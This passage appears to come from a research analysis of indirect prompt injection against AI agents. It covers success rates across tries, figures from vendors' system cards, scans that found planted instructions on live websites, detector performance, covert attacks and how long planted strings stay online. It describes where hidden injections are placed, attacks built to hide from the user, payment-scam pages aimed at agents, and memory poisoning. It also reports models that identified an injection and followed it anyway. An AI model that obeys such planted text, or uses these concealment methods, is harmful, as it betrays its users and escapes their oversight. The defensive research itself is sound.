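The table separates goals an attacker can achieve through the agent's answer, such as adding false information, from goals that require a change in an application, such as sending an email or editing a file. Stealing access keys usually requires the second kind. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these much better, but attacks on the other five agents still succeeded in 59–91% of cases. On Sonnet 5, the overall rate of 30.66% is almost four times the rate for the second kind, so it overstates the risk of theft or sabotage.

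Revising the injection raised the success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 4.00% on the first try to 78.91% after eight. An attacker who targets one person's agent and can test on a copy may therefore need only a handful of tries. A broadcaster needs more tests, because each version has to be tried on many tasks to see whether it works beyond the one that prompted the revision.

The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, or 27.73%. If the agents had failed independently of one another, the rates in the table would predict about 12%. About 90% of the tasks broken on Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, were also broken on all six others. Some pages and requests apparently make an attack easier whatever the model. The same text did not necessarily work on all seven agents, because the attacker revised it separately for each.

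### Where a shared string falls between the two rates

The original injections roughly estimate the attempt-averaged rate $A$ in the inequality $A\le B\le C$, derived earlier from the table of strings and reading contexts, because they are many different strings that nobody had adapted to these agents. The revised injections roughly estimate the per-task search rate $C$, because the attacker could write a new text for every task. An attacker who plants one string has a success rate between the two, so the revised rates overstate what that string would do.

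For 10,000 readers whose agents run on GPT-5.5, the predicted number of victims ranges from 49 to 6,523. For Sonnet 5, it ranges from 205 to 3,066. The six handwritten templates that Chen and colleagues tested in AgentDojo suggest that the best of a few untailored templates may produce far fewer victims than the upper end of the range, but an attacker with thousands of candidates could find one more effective than the best of six.

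Neither end of the range is exact. The original injections do not quite measure $A$, because each string ran only on its own page and task. Measuring $A$ would require running every string on every task. Many strings might do worse on other pages, since whoever planted them could have written them for the pages where they appeared. If every string worked only on its own page, the measured rate would be 100%, while the best single string would work on one task in 1,024. With measured rates of 4% or less, this error matters less than the large gap between the ends, but the lower figure is not a guaranteed minimum for $B$.

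Stopping at the first success treats a text that worked once by luck as one that works reliably, just as retries inflate the success rates of jailbreaks. If every text the attacker writes for a task has a 1-in-64 chance of working, a search of 64 tries still succeeds 63% of the time. Rerunning the successful texts would show how much of the increase came from luck. The measured rate could also be lower than the true $C$ for a resistant agent, because 64 tries may be too few to find a text that works.

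The tasks in the experiment also differ more than the readers of a single page do. Each task has its own page, while everyone who reads a planted page sees the same surrounding text and often asks for similar things. This similarity should help a shared string succeed, though the experiment doesn't measure how much.

### Rates in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards report injection results in several ways, and the figures vary greatly with the method of reporting.

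The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates by number of tries, VentureBeat reports. When the agent controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 tries, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded, but that result alone doesn't show how vulnerable the model is elsewhere.

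For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports how often a single attempt succeeds when the attacker adapts its injections. According to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade succeeded on 7.03% of attempts in a coding environment, and safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The rise from 0% on the earlier model's coding test is little evidence that the newer model is weaker, because the attacker and the environment may both have differed. Anthropic also had professional red-teamers attack the model in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training.

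The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is strong evidence that the risk has fallen, including the risk from planted pages. If a thorough search finds no working text for any scenario, then no shared string works on those scenarios either, since $B\le C$. But with only 129 scenarios tested, an equally capable attacker might still be able to break about 2% of similar ones. The result also covers only Anthropic's own software, and another company's agent that runs on the same model may lack its protections.

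The 2.0% success rate within 15 tries on Opus 5, mentioned earlier, comes from another test in this card. Gray Swan built that benchmark with government institutes, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Schneier on Security reports a 15-try rate of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and single-try rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These attacks are general-purpose, so their average should predict the success of a planted text better than an average that includes every failed draft. Attacks that someone revises for each task succeed far more often. On this benchmark, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 within 15 tries 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.66% within 64 tries in *BrowseSafe++*. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 20.8% and 65.23%. Different tasks, goals and numbers of tries account for part of the gap.

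The same study ran some of the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026 on its collected injections, without revising the texts. It measured how often a model followed an injection that it had correctly identified as an attack in a separate test. The rate was 1.59% of pages for GPT-6 Astra, 12.66% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Claude figures are much higher than the 2.0% for Opus 5, but the judge in this test counted any movement towards the planted instruction, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. The prompt also told the agents to finish the job without asking for confirmation. The definition of success can make a large difference. Sonnet 5 followed injections it had identified on 19.74% of pages, while the original injections achieved the attacker's full goal against it on only 2.05% of tasks in the revision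 experiment.

None of these system-card figures measures how often one unchanged text works across different scenarios. The tests behind them vary the attack, the scenario or both, and keep only the model and its safeguards the same.

### What a rate after many tries reveals

Some developers publish attack success rates for both a single try and $k$ tries. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the rate after $k$ tries would be $1-(1-p)^k$. The published $k$-try rates are often lower than this, as in the figures from The Decoder for Claude Opus 4.5 given earlier.

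| Model and test | One try | Number of tries $k$ | Published rate after $k$ tries | $1-(1-p)^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, a different Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark as the row above | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
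| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, revised injections | 4.00% | 8 | 78.91% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, revised injections | 4.00% | 64 | 93.55% | 93% |

A shortfall appears when some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose the chance per try is $p$ in a given scenario and varies between scenarios with mean $\mu$. With two independent tries, the difference between the equal-chance prediction and the actual rate is

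$$\left[1-(1-\mu)^2\right]-E\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]=E[p^2]-\mu^2=\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The shortfall after two tries equals the variance of $p$, which also raises the rerun rate above the average. With more tries the formula is more complicated, but the shortfall is still zero only if every scenario has the same chance of success. Most extra tries go to scenarios where an injection has already succeeded or never will.

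The published Opus 4.5 figures closely match a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The model predicts success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Other distributions could fit too, but any of them must include many targets that are very hard to break.

Flash-Lite's rate after eight tries, by contrast, was almost three times the equal-chance prediction, because the attacker learned from each failure. The rate matches the prediction at 64 tries only by coincidence. The chance per try was equivalent to about 18% over the first eight tries and about 2% over the remaining 56, since the attacker had already broken the easy tasks.

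Whether we can infer anything about a broadcast from a shortfall depends on what stays the same between tries. The concentrated and even worlds from earlier both have an average success rate of 0.4%, but the best string works on 80% of readers in the first and 0.4% in the second. If an attacker tries 15 different random strings on a reader, the chance that at least one works is 5.8% in both worlds. A developer would therefore publish 0.4% and 5.8% in either case, even though the best string works on 200 times as many readers in the concentrated world. Those figures are close to the 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

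If the attacker instead repeats one randomly chosen string 15 times, the rate stays near 0.5% in the concentrated world, because 995 of the 1,000 strings never work. In the even world it still rises to 5.8%, because each run has its own chance of success.

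## Injections found on live websites

People do plant the same injection text on many live websites, which tests on chosen strings cannot show. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one template appeared on 1,018 hosts (a host is a single website or server). Most of the people reusing these templates own the site and want to keep AI crawlers off it, and few seem to have tuned their text to work.

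### How common planted instructions are

Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores billions of web pages a month. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition. Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups with the same structure, and kept 12,075 of the 27,860 from Common Crawl.

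Those injections were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues call this a lower bound. Their search would miss unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, and pages that show the instruction only to visitors identified as AI agents. Common Crawl also holds little from social media or behind logins.

The search phrases also affect what the scan appears to show about attackers. In 99% of the confirmed injections, the text directly tries to replace the model's current task, but the phrases were meant to find that kind of text. *BrowseSafe++*, whose pages came partly from a trained classifier, labels only about 11% of its injections "ignore previous". The two studies' labels don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a phrase search finds one style of injection and misses many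 others.

The two scanning services, Censys and Shodan, added 3,312 injections on hosts that Common Crawl may never visit. The researchers found them by querying for the same phrases, so there is no total to divide them by. They help describe what people plant, but not how common injections are.

### The same text on many hosts

Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections into templates by replacing numbers and random character strings with placeholders and then matching texts that shared more than about three quarters of their words. This gave 363 templates, of which 144 occurred only once. The table lists six of the ten most common.

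| What the template tells the model to do | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story on a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a different website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed text without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Treat this page as the only reliable source | 541 | 540 | 1 |

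Four of the ten most common templates each appear on a single host, where the operator repeated the line across its own site. Only two of the ten, a prompt for random numbers and a prompt for endless repetition, appear on more than 15 hosts. These two provide most of the evidence that templates are reused between sites.

The second of these probably has one origin. Injections appeared on only 285 hosts in Common Crawl, so at least 733 of the template's 1,018 hosts must have come from the scanning services. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, send an injection in an HTTP header named X-LLM. HTTP headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of the page and that browsers don't display. The most likely explanation is that these are the same servers, and that one operator or one piece of server software set the header on all of them. Khodayari and colleagues don't identify the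 source, so this is a guess from the counts.

Either way, the example shows how easily someone can put one string on a thousand servers. It is much weaker evidence that the string works, because a site owner may copy a line seen elsewhere without trying it on a model.

### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from third parties whose content a platform publishes, such as employers who post job adverts, and 1.8% came from users who wrote comments or posts. These last two groups are closer to the attacker in the broadcast argument, who uses someone else's page to reach its readers. Users planted only 220 injections, on 127 pages, but these were spread over 81 hosts.

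Most of the aims are not criminal either. The counts below cover all three data sources, and one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense or useless output | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
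| Make the model run a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

An employer who wants to expose automated applicants may add a line to a job advert asking any AI to include a certain phrase in the application. Some site owners mean to help, such as Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, whose article on web injections opens with a notice asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. Destructive commands and data theft make up about 1% of the injections. Many of the commands are crude, including one that addresses a database that a model summarising a web page would have no connection to.

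Khodayari and colleagues also found that injections were rarer among the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity, and most concentrated between positions 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies were exceptions, with raised rates even in the top 1,000. Job boards and shops publish text that other people write, which gives an outsider a way to place an injection on a busy site.

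This pattern limits what current injections can do, because text on a little-known site needs some other way to attract agents, such as a high search ranking. It also means that the scan mostly found injections placed by people with no reason to choose a strong string. An attacker who does have a reason may behave quite differently from a blogger who dislikes crawlers.

### One hundred real injections on 13 models

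Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the injected prompts the team had found. They removed duplicates, picked one page for each remaining prompt, and drew 100 prompts at random. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the planted instruction.

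| Form of the page | What the model receives | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code, including comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

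The errors occurred because long inputs exceeded some models' input limits. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, so the errors explain little of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues attribute it to structure. Source code shows when text sits in a comment or a style rule hides it, and a model can use this as a warning. Converting the page to plain text removes these cues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

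Small open models followed 4.2% of the injections, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for both medium-sized models and closed ones. The closed group contained only GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, which together followed five injections in 800 runs. On plain text alone, every group except the small models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. For the closed models, that range requires at least five successes in 200 runs, so all five must have occurred on plain text, a rate of 2.5%. An agent program that converts pages to plain text before passing them to a closed model would therefore face about four times the published rate, although five successes are too few for a precise estimate.

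None of these figures is the success rate of the best prompt. The 3.9% on plain text amounts to about 51 successes in 1,300 runs. Those could come from three prompts that worked on all 13 models and a fourth that worked on 12, with the other 96 failing every time. In that case, someone who planted one of the three strongest prompts would have succeeded on every model tested. The same total could also come from 51 prompts that each worked on only one model, and some of those successes might not recur in a rerun. Khodayari and colleagues break their results down by model and page form, not by prompt, so their figures fit either case. They plan to include effectiveness labels in their public data set, which could allow others to calculate a rate for each prompt.

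The sampling also gave a string on a thousand hosts the same chance of selection as one on a single page, so 3.9% is an average over different wordings, not the success rate of a typical planted page. The people who wrote most of these texts probably never tested them. When *BrowseSafe++* let an automated attacker revise similar texts, success rates rose many times over, as the previous section described.

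Summarising is also easier to defend than most agent work, because the models had no tools and the request did not invite them to carry out steps found on the page. A coding agent told by a user to follow a project's setup guide might comply with an injection far more often, while agents with filters or stricter developer instructions might comply less. Khodayari and colleagues say that compliance could be higher or lower in other settings, and that they did not test whether a hijacked summary would lead to a harmful action later.

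### From the planted page to the model

The reach of an injection planted on a web page depends on how many agents open the page and how many of the programs that fetch it pass the injected text to the model. Web crawls count copies of the text and measure neither of these, so a page that no agent has ever opened counts the same as one that agents open every minute.

Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so a program that fetches a page usually has to choose what to keep. The four forms in the summarising test imply which planted texts can reach the model. The injection counts in this table again cover all three data sources.

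| Where the text sits | Injections | Plain text | Snapshot | HTML | Raw response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Comments, metadata, data for search engines | 2,892 | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | Mostly yes | Depends on how the page hides the text | Yes | Yes |

About half of the injections are in headers, which an agent sees only if its program passes on the whole server response. The most widely copied text in the study, a template found on 1,018 hosts, may therefore reach very few agents. By contrast, text that a style rule hides from people, for example by shrinking it or matching its colour to the background, often survives conversion to plain text. Over 90% of the injections in ordinary page elements that the researchers could still find in January 2026 were hidden from people in ways like these.

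The 3.9% success rate may also be low because some injections never reached the models. If the 100 sampled prompts had the same mix of positions as the full collection, only about 30% of them would have survived conversion to plain text, and the success rate among models that received the instruction would be about 13%. The sample probably had a different mix, since removing duplicates would have removed many identical headers, so the true figure could be much closer to 3.9%. Without knowing which prompts got through, readers can't tell whether a model resisted an instruction or never saw it.

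Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 agents open a page whose planted text is hidden by a style rule. The software of 3,000 agents converts the page to text and includes the hidden part, while the other 7,000 receive only what a person would see, so the injection's reach is 3,000. If it works on 4% of the agents that receive it, it compromises 120. Multiplying 4% by all 10,000 visits would predict 400. The opposite mistake is to multiply the reach by a success rate that already counts undelivered texts as failures, which accounts for non-delivery twice.

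A broadcaster who understands this will put the text in the visible body of the page, which nearly every program passes on. People can then see the text too, and may report it. An instruction that looks like an ordinary setup step avoids this problem, since none of the human reviewers in the README study described earlier identified the malicious step.

### Pages that a browser agent had already opened

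*BrowseSafe++* comes closer to measuring reach because it starts with pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The initial pool combined all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged as possible injections with up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates.

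Three language models then voted twice each on whether a candidate page contained an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of the six votes in favor. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates. So agents in everyday use do open pages with planted instructions, and a single product's agent opened tens of thousands of them. The study does not report how often the agent obeyed them at the time.

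The 5.3% is a share of pages that already looked suspicious, not of all web pages or all the pages this agent read. The researchers do not publish the total number of pages the agent opened. The 58,036 is also an incomplete count, because it omits pages that neither the classifier nor the patterns caught, as well as pattern matches beyond the daily limit. A panel of language models decided which pages to keep, and a stricter or looser panel would have kept a different number.

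Removing duplicates discarded the number of visits to each page, which matters most for a broadcast because it would have shown how many agents one planted text had reached. If 1,000 users' agents opened the same poisoned page, the collection contains it only once.

The benchmark shows less reuse than the web crawl. After further checks, 32,187 of the pages entered the benchmark. They contain 30,552 distinct injections, counting identical texts once and leaving out those with inconsistent labels, so most texts appeared on a single page in the collection. Part of the contrast with the 54 dominant templates comes from the method, because two texts that differ by one word are separate here but would share a template in the work of Khodayari and colleagues. The agent also read private material. Emails and shared documents make up about 31% of the full benchmark, which includes 6,488 older examples,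 and a text in someone's inbox is meant for few readers.

The positions differ too. Comments and other blocks of user-written text hold about a quarter of the injections in *BrowseSafe++*, while users had planted only about 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Hidden text and HTML comments are rare in *BrowseSafe++*, but this does not show that agents mostly meet visible injections planted by outsiders, because the selection procedure favours visible positions. *BrowseSafe++* kept an injection only if it appeared in all four forms of the page, including a screenshot. If one did not, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, and dropped it after three failures.

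In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. This detail does fit a broadcaster, since someone pasting a generic instruction for machines might ignore the page's language, while someone writing for its human readers would hardly do so.

### Scans by security companies

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl. It matched known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to deter AI agents, including one that lures an agent to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number meant to steal data and some meant to delete the files on a user's machine, though it judged the deletion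 attempts unlikely to succeed. It saw little use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of injections Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. Google does not publish the underlying counts. If the starting count was as small as the 13 data-theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found, the rise would be about four cases. In *BrowseSafe++*, the number of distinct dated injections fell from 13,500 in the last quarter of 2025 to 4,281 in the first quarter of 2026, but those numbers depend on how many pages the researchers collected and on counting each text only at its first appearance. Neither series reliably shows the trend.

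The security company Forcepoint looked for individual cases instead of counting them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one of Forcepoint's ten examples contains a payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and complete transaction instructions. Another tells a coding assistant to delete files, and a third asks for a secret access key. Others are closer to advertising, such as a text that tells the model to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani argues that the precise amount and steps in the payment text show that its writer meant it for immediate use. He may be right, but the article does not report any agent following any of the ten injections.

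Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it interprets as a sign of organised tools. It also found one text that looked like a widely distributed test, perhaps meant to identify vulnerable systems before a more harmful attack. If the broadcast argument is right, attackers would run tests like this to choose a string, but someone who was harmlessly curious would leave the same kind of text.

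### A fake library and a fake crypto site

The clearest evidence of criminals using planted pages comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns. The first used a website with documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled the page with keywords so that it would rank high when a person or an agent searched for the library or for help with an error. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix the error, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The attackers also put the demand in JSON-LD, a data format that search engines read and browsers don't display. Human visitors saw a request for the same payment.

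Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, then tested it with 26 models on a real attacker's page, in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the models paid: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test is unusually close to a broadcast because the page was a real attack and every model saw the same one. But 4 of 26 is the share of models that paid, and the share of visiting agents that would pay depends on which models they run on. If 30% of the agents that opened the page ran on one of those four, up to 30% might pay, and if none did, the page would earn nothing.

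The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the agent had no spending limit and was instructed to operate independently and choose its own tools. Zscaler reports one result for each model and no success rate over repeated runs.

Nobody has shown that a real agent fell for the page. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so the money may have come from earlier fraud. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspects the small price is deliberate, because a payment of $1 to $5 would raise no alarm and stay within an agent's usual spending limit. A broadcast attacker can still profit from such small payments if enough agents read the page.

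Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten GitHub repositories, each pointing to a similar site. The sites' themes include restaurant bookings, visa applications, sneaker sales, market data and image rights. An agent looking for a visa tool lands on the visa site and finds a payment demand that fits its task. The attacker doesn't need one string that works on every task, because the search engine directs each agent to a site that matches its search. Each page is a small broadcast to agents doing similar work, and its success rate may be well above what a single string could achieve across all ten audiences.

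The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on 6 July that two of the 26 models accepted the fake site, each in a different test. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent read the fake page alongside other websites but not the real DeBank, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent read the fake page alone. No model accepted it when Zscaler also gave the agent the genuine site. The fake page's success therefore depended partly on what else the agent had read, which an attacker can influence through search rankings but cannot determine in advance.

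## Detection, removal and the lifetime of a shared string

When thousands of agents read the same planted string, defenders get thousands of chances to notice it. Once a user, site owner or security company does, the site can delete the text, an agent's developer can add a filter that blocks it, and a model developer can train the next version to ignore it. Any of these can stop the string for many readers at once. An attacker who sends a different text to each victim is less vulnerable to this, because defenders have to find each text separately.

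This objection holds even if one string works on most readers, since a string that lasts an hour does little harm. Its strength depends on how often filters catch such strings, how soon someone notices and reports one that gets through, and how quickly anyone acts on the report.

### Filters that check the page first

Some agents use a detector, a program that checks each page for injections before the agent's main model receives it. *BrowseSafe++* trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. They were trained on pairs of pages that differed only in the injection, so that they would not learn to recognise topics or layouts common in attacked pages.

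Detector tests usually report two numbers. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pages that the detector wrongly flags. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection, with recall $R$, the share of attacked pages that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is low if either precision ($P$) or recall ($R$) is low. On HTML, the text detector reached an F1 of 98.29 out of 100 with a false-positive rate of 1.35%. The test had equal numbers of clean and attacked pages, so these figures imply that the detector caught about 98% of the attacks. It did worse on Markdown, text with simple formatting marks, and on the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that a browser builds for screen readers. The researchers also asked large models to classify the same pages.

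| Detector (F1 / false-positive rate) | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99% | 88.96 / 21.21% | 89.67 / 19.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 / 25.32% | 89.54 / 20.98% | 87.44 / 27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |

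GPT-6 Astra, the best of the large models, wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacked HTML pages. These scores probably overstate every detector's performance, because the collection includes only injections that a classifier or a text pattern had already found. New combinations of technique, position and goal kept appearing in 2026, so a detector may need regular retraining.

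False alarms matter more on the open web than in a test where half the pages carry an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in a million, which is a lower bound. At a false-positive rate of 1.35%, a detector would wrongly flag about 13,500 clean pages for every eight attacked ones. An agent's maker can still block every flagged page and accept losing the clean ones. But nobody can investigate that many alarms, so blocking a page for one product's users will rarely lead to its removal.

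A model can also follow an injection that it is able to detect. Fifteen models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of them (74.15%) the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. The judge used a loose definition of following, but the result still suggests that a separate check before the task could stop many of these attacks, though it would also produce the false alarms shown in the table.

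### Misses that every reader shares

A detector that scores a page the same way every time either blocks a string for all its users or lets it through to all of them, provided the page reaches it in the same form. In one experiment, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. If 10,000 agents behind this detector read one page with a randomly chosen injection, an average of 547 will receive it, but the actual number will be either 10,000, with a 5.47% chance, or zero. An attacker who can test strings against a copy of the detector would need about 18 tries on average to find one that passes, and that string would reach all 10,000 agents.

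The string must also work on the agent. *BrowseSafe++* tested both conditions by placing the detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and letting an automated attacker revise each injection.

| Agent | Original injection | Within 8 tries | Within 64 tries | Completes the user's task on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite alone | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% | 97.85% |
| Flash-Lite with the detector | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% | 91.21% |

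The detector cut the success of unrevised injections by about two thirds but had much less effect on a persistent attacker. Of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 used pages that the detector had passed. The average number of tries rose from about 10 to 17. Finding a string that also works on many tasks would take a broadcaster more tries than this experiment allowed for.

Differences between readers limit how widely a miss is shared. Of the attacks caught with the open model GPT-OSS 20B as the detector, 18.49% were flagged in only one of the three text forms. Its recall was 73.70% on its best single form and 87.68% when a flag on any form counted. A string that the detector misses in Markdown may therefore be caught for agents that read HTML. A product could scan several forms of each page, although false alarms would also accumulate. Different makers may also use different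 detectors, so a miss is most clearly shared among users of one product.

### Attacks that the user never hears about

Agents that read an injected page can warn their users. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, the two closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, against 4.8% for small open models. If 1,000 agents read a page each day and a quarter of them warn their users, 250 users a day receive a warning, and one who contacts the site could be enough to get the string removed. However, the injected texts in that test were mostly crude, and an attacker who tests strings in advance can discard any that draw a warning. A warning also doesn't always prevent harm. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

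*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the attack success rate into covert successes, where the agent's final reply doesn't reveal the injected action, and overt successes, where it does. Across 2,087 successful attacks, the difference usually came from what the agent did after the injected action. In 67.70% of the covert cases, the agent went back to the user's task and its reply described that task. In 70.92% of the overt cases, the agent stopped after the injected action and reported it.

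They then designed an attack that poses as the user and tells the agent to resume the original task afterwards. The table compares it with an earlier attack, which poses as an urgent note from the user, on the 949 AgentDojo pairs without defences.

| Model | Earlier attack: all successes | Earlier attack: covert | New attack: all successes | New attack: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 37.62% | 29.72% | 55.43% | 36.04% |
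| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.02% | 11.80% | 32.46% | 23.81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 9.80% | 38.46% | 17.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 34.67% | 47.84% | 38.46% |

The new attack produced more covert successes on every model, but it also produced more overt ones on all except Llama, because it succeeded more often overall. On Qwen3, overt successes rose from about 8% to 19% of runs. A broadcaster who wants a string to last would prefer the earlier attack on that model, since each overt success is a chance for someone to report the page.

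The new attack also opens with the user's name, which a public page cannot do for every reader. The instruction to resume the user's task doesn't need a name, and Lee and colleagues tested it separately. Adding it to a plain planted command raised the share of successful attacks that stayed covert from 8–45% to 31–70%, depending on the model.

These results come from older models, and a language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack. Lee and colleagues looked only at the final reply to a single request, so users who watch the agent's steps or keep talking to it might notice more. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 met the concealment criteria in less than a quarter of its harmful actions, which suggests covert success may be rarer on stronger models.

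An injection can also cause harm long after the agent has left the page. Forcepoint described hidden page text that an agent stores in its memory and trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Radware similarly showed that an injected command could be stored in ChatGPT's memory. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025. A user who notices odd behaviour weeks later has little reason to suspect the original page, and deleting that page doesn't clear the agent's memory.

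### How long planted text stays online

Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the Common Crawl pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already carried an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. Site owners planted most of these injections and have no reason to remove them, so the figures are weak evidence of how long hostile strings last.

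The method also favours long-lasting injections, because it starts from those still online in October 2025 and looks backwards. Suppose ten site owners each keep one injection on their pages permanently, while attackers plant 100 a year that each last a week. On any given day, a scan would find the ten permanent injections and about two of the attackers'. Of the injections it found, 84% would have been online a year earlier, although 91% of all the injections online during that year lasted only a week.

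Of the 4,608 injections that Khodayari and colleagues had found in ordinary page elements, 1,583 (34%) were missing when they loaded the pages in January 2026. If injections kept disappearing at that pace, half would be gone in about five months. Some of these pages were expired listings or changed forms, so the injections may have disappeared without anyone noticing them. The researchers call the result ambiguous because a site may also show automated browsers a different page.

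### From a report to a fix

No published data appear to measure how long a planted string survives after someone reports it. Security researchers do publish how long companies take to fix the product flaws that make injections dangerous, and those times range from days to many months.

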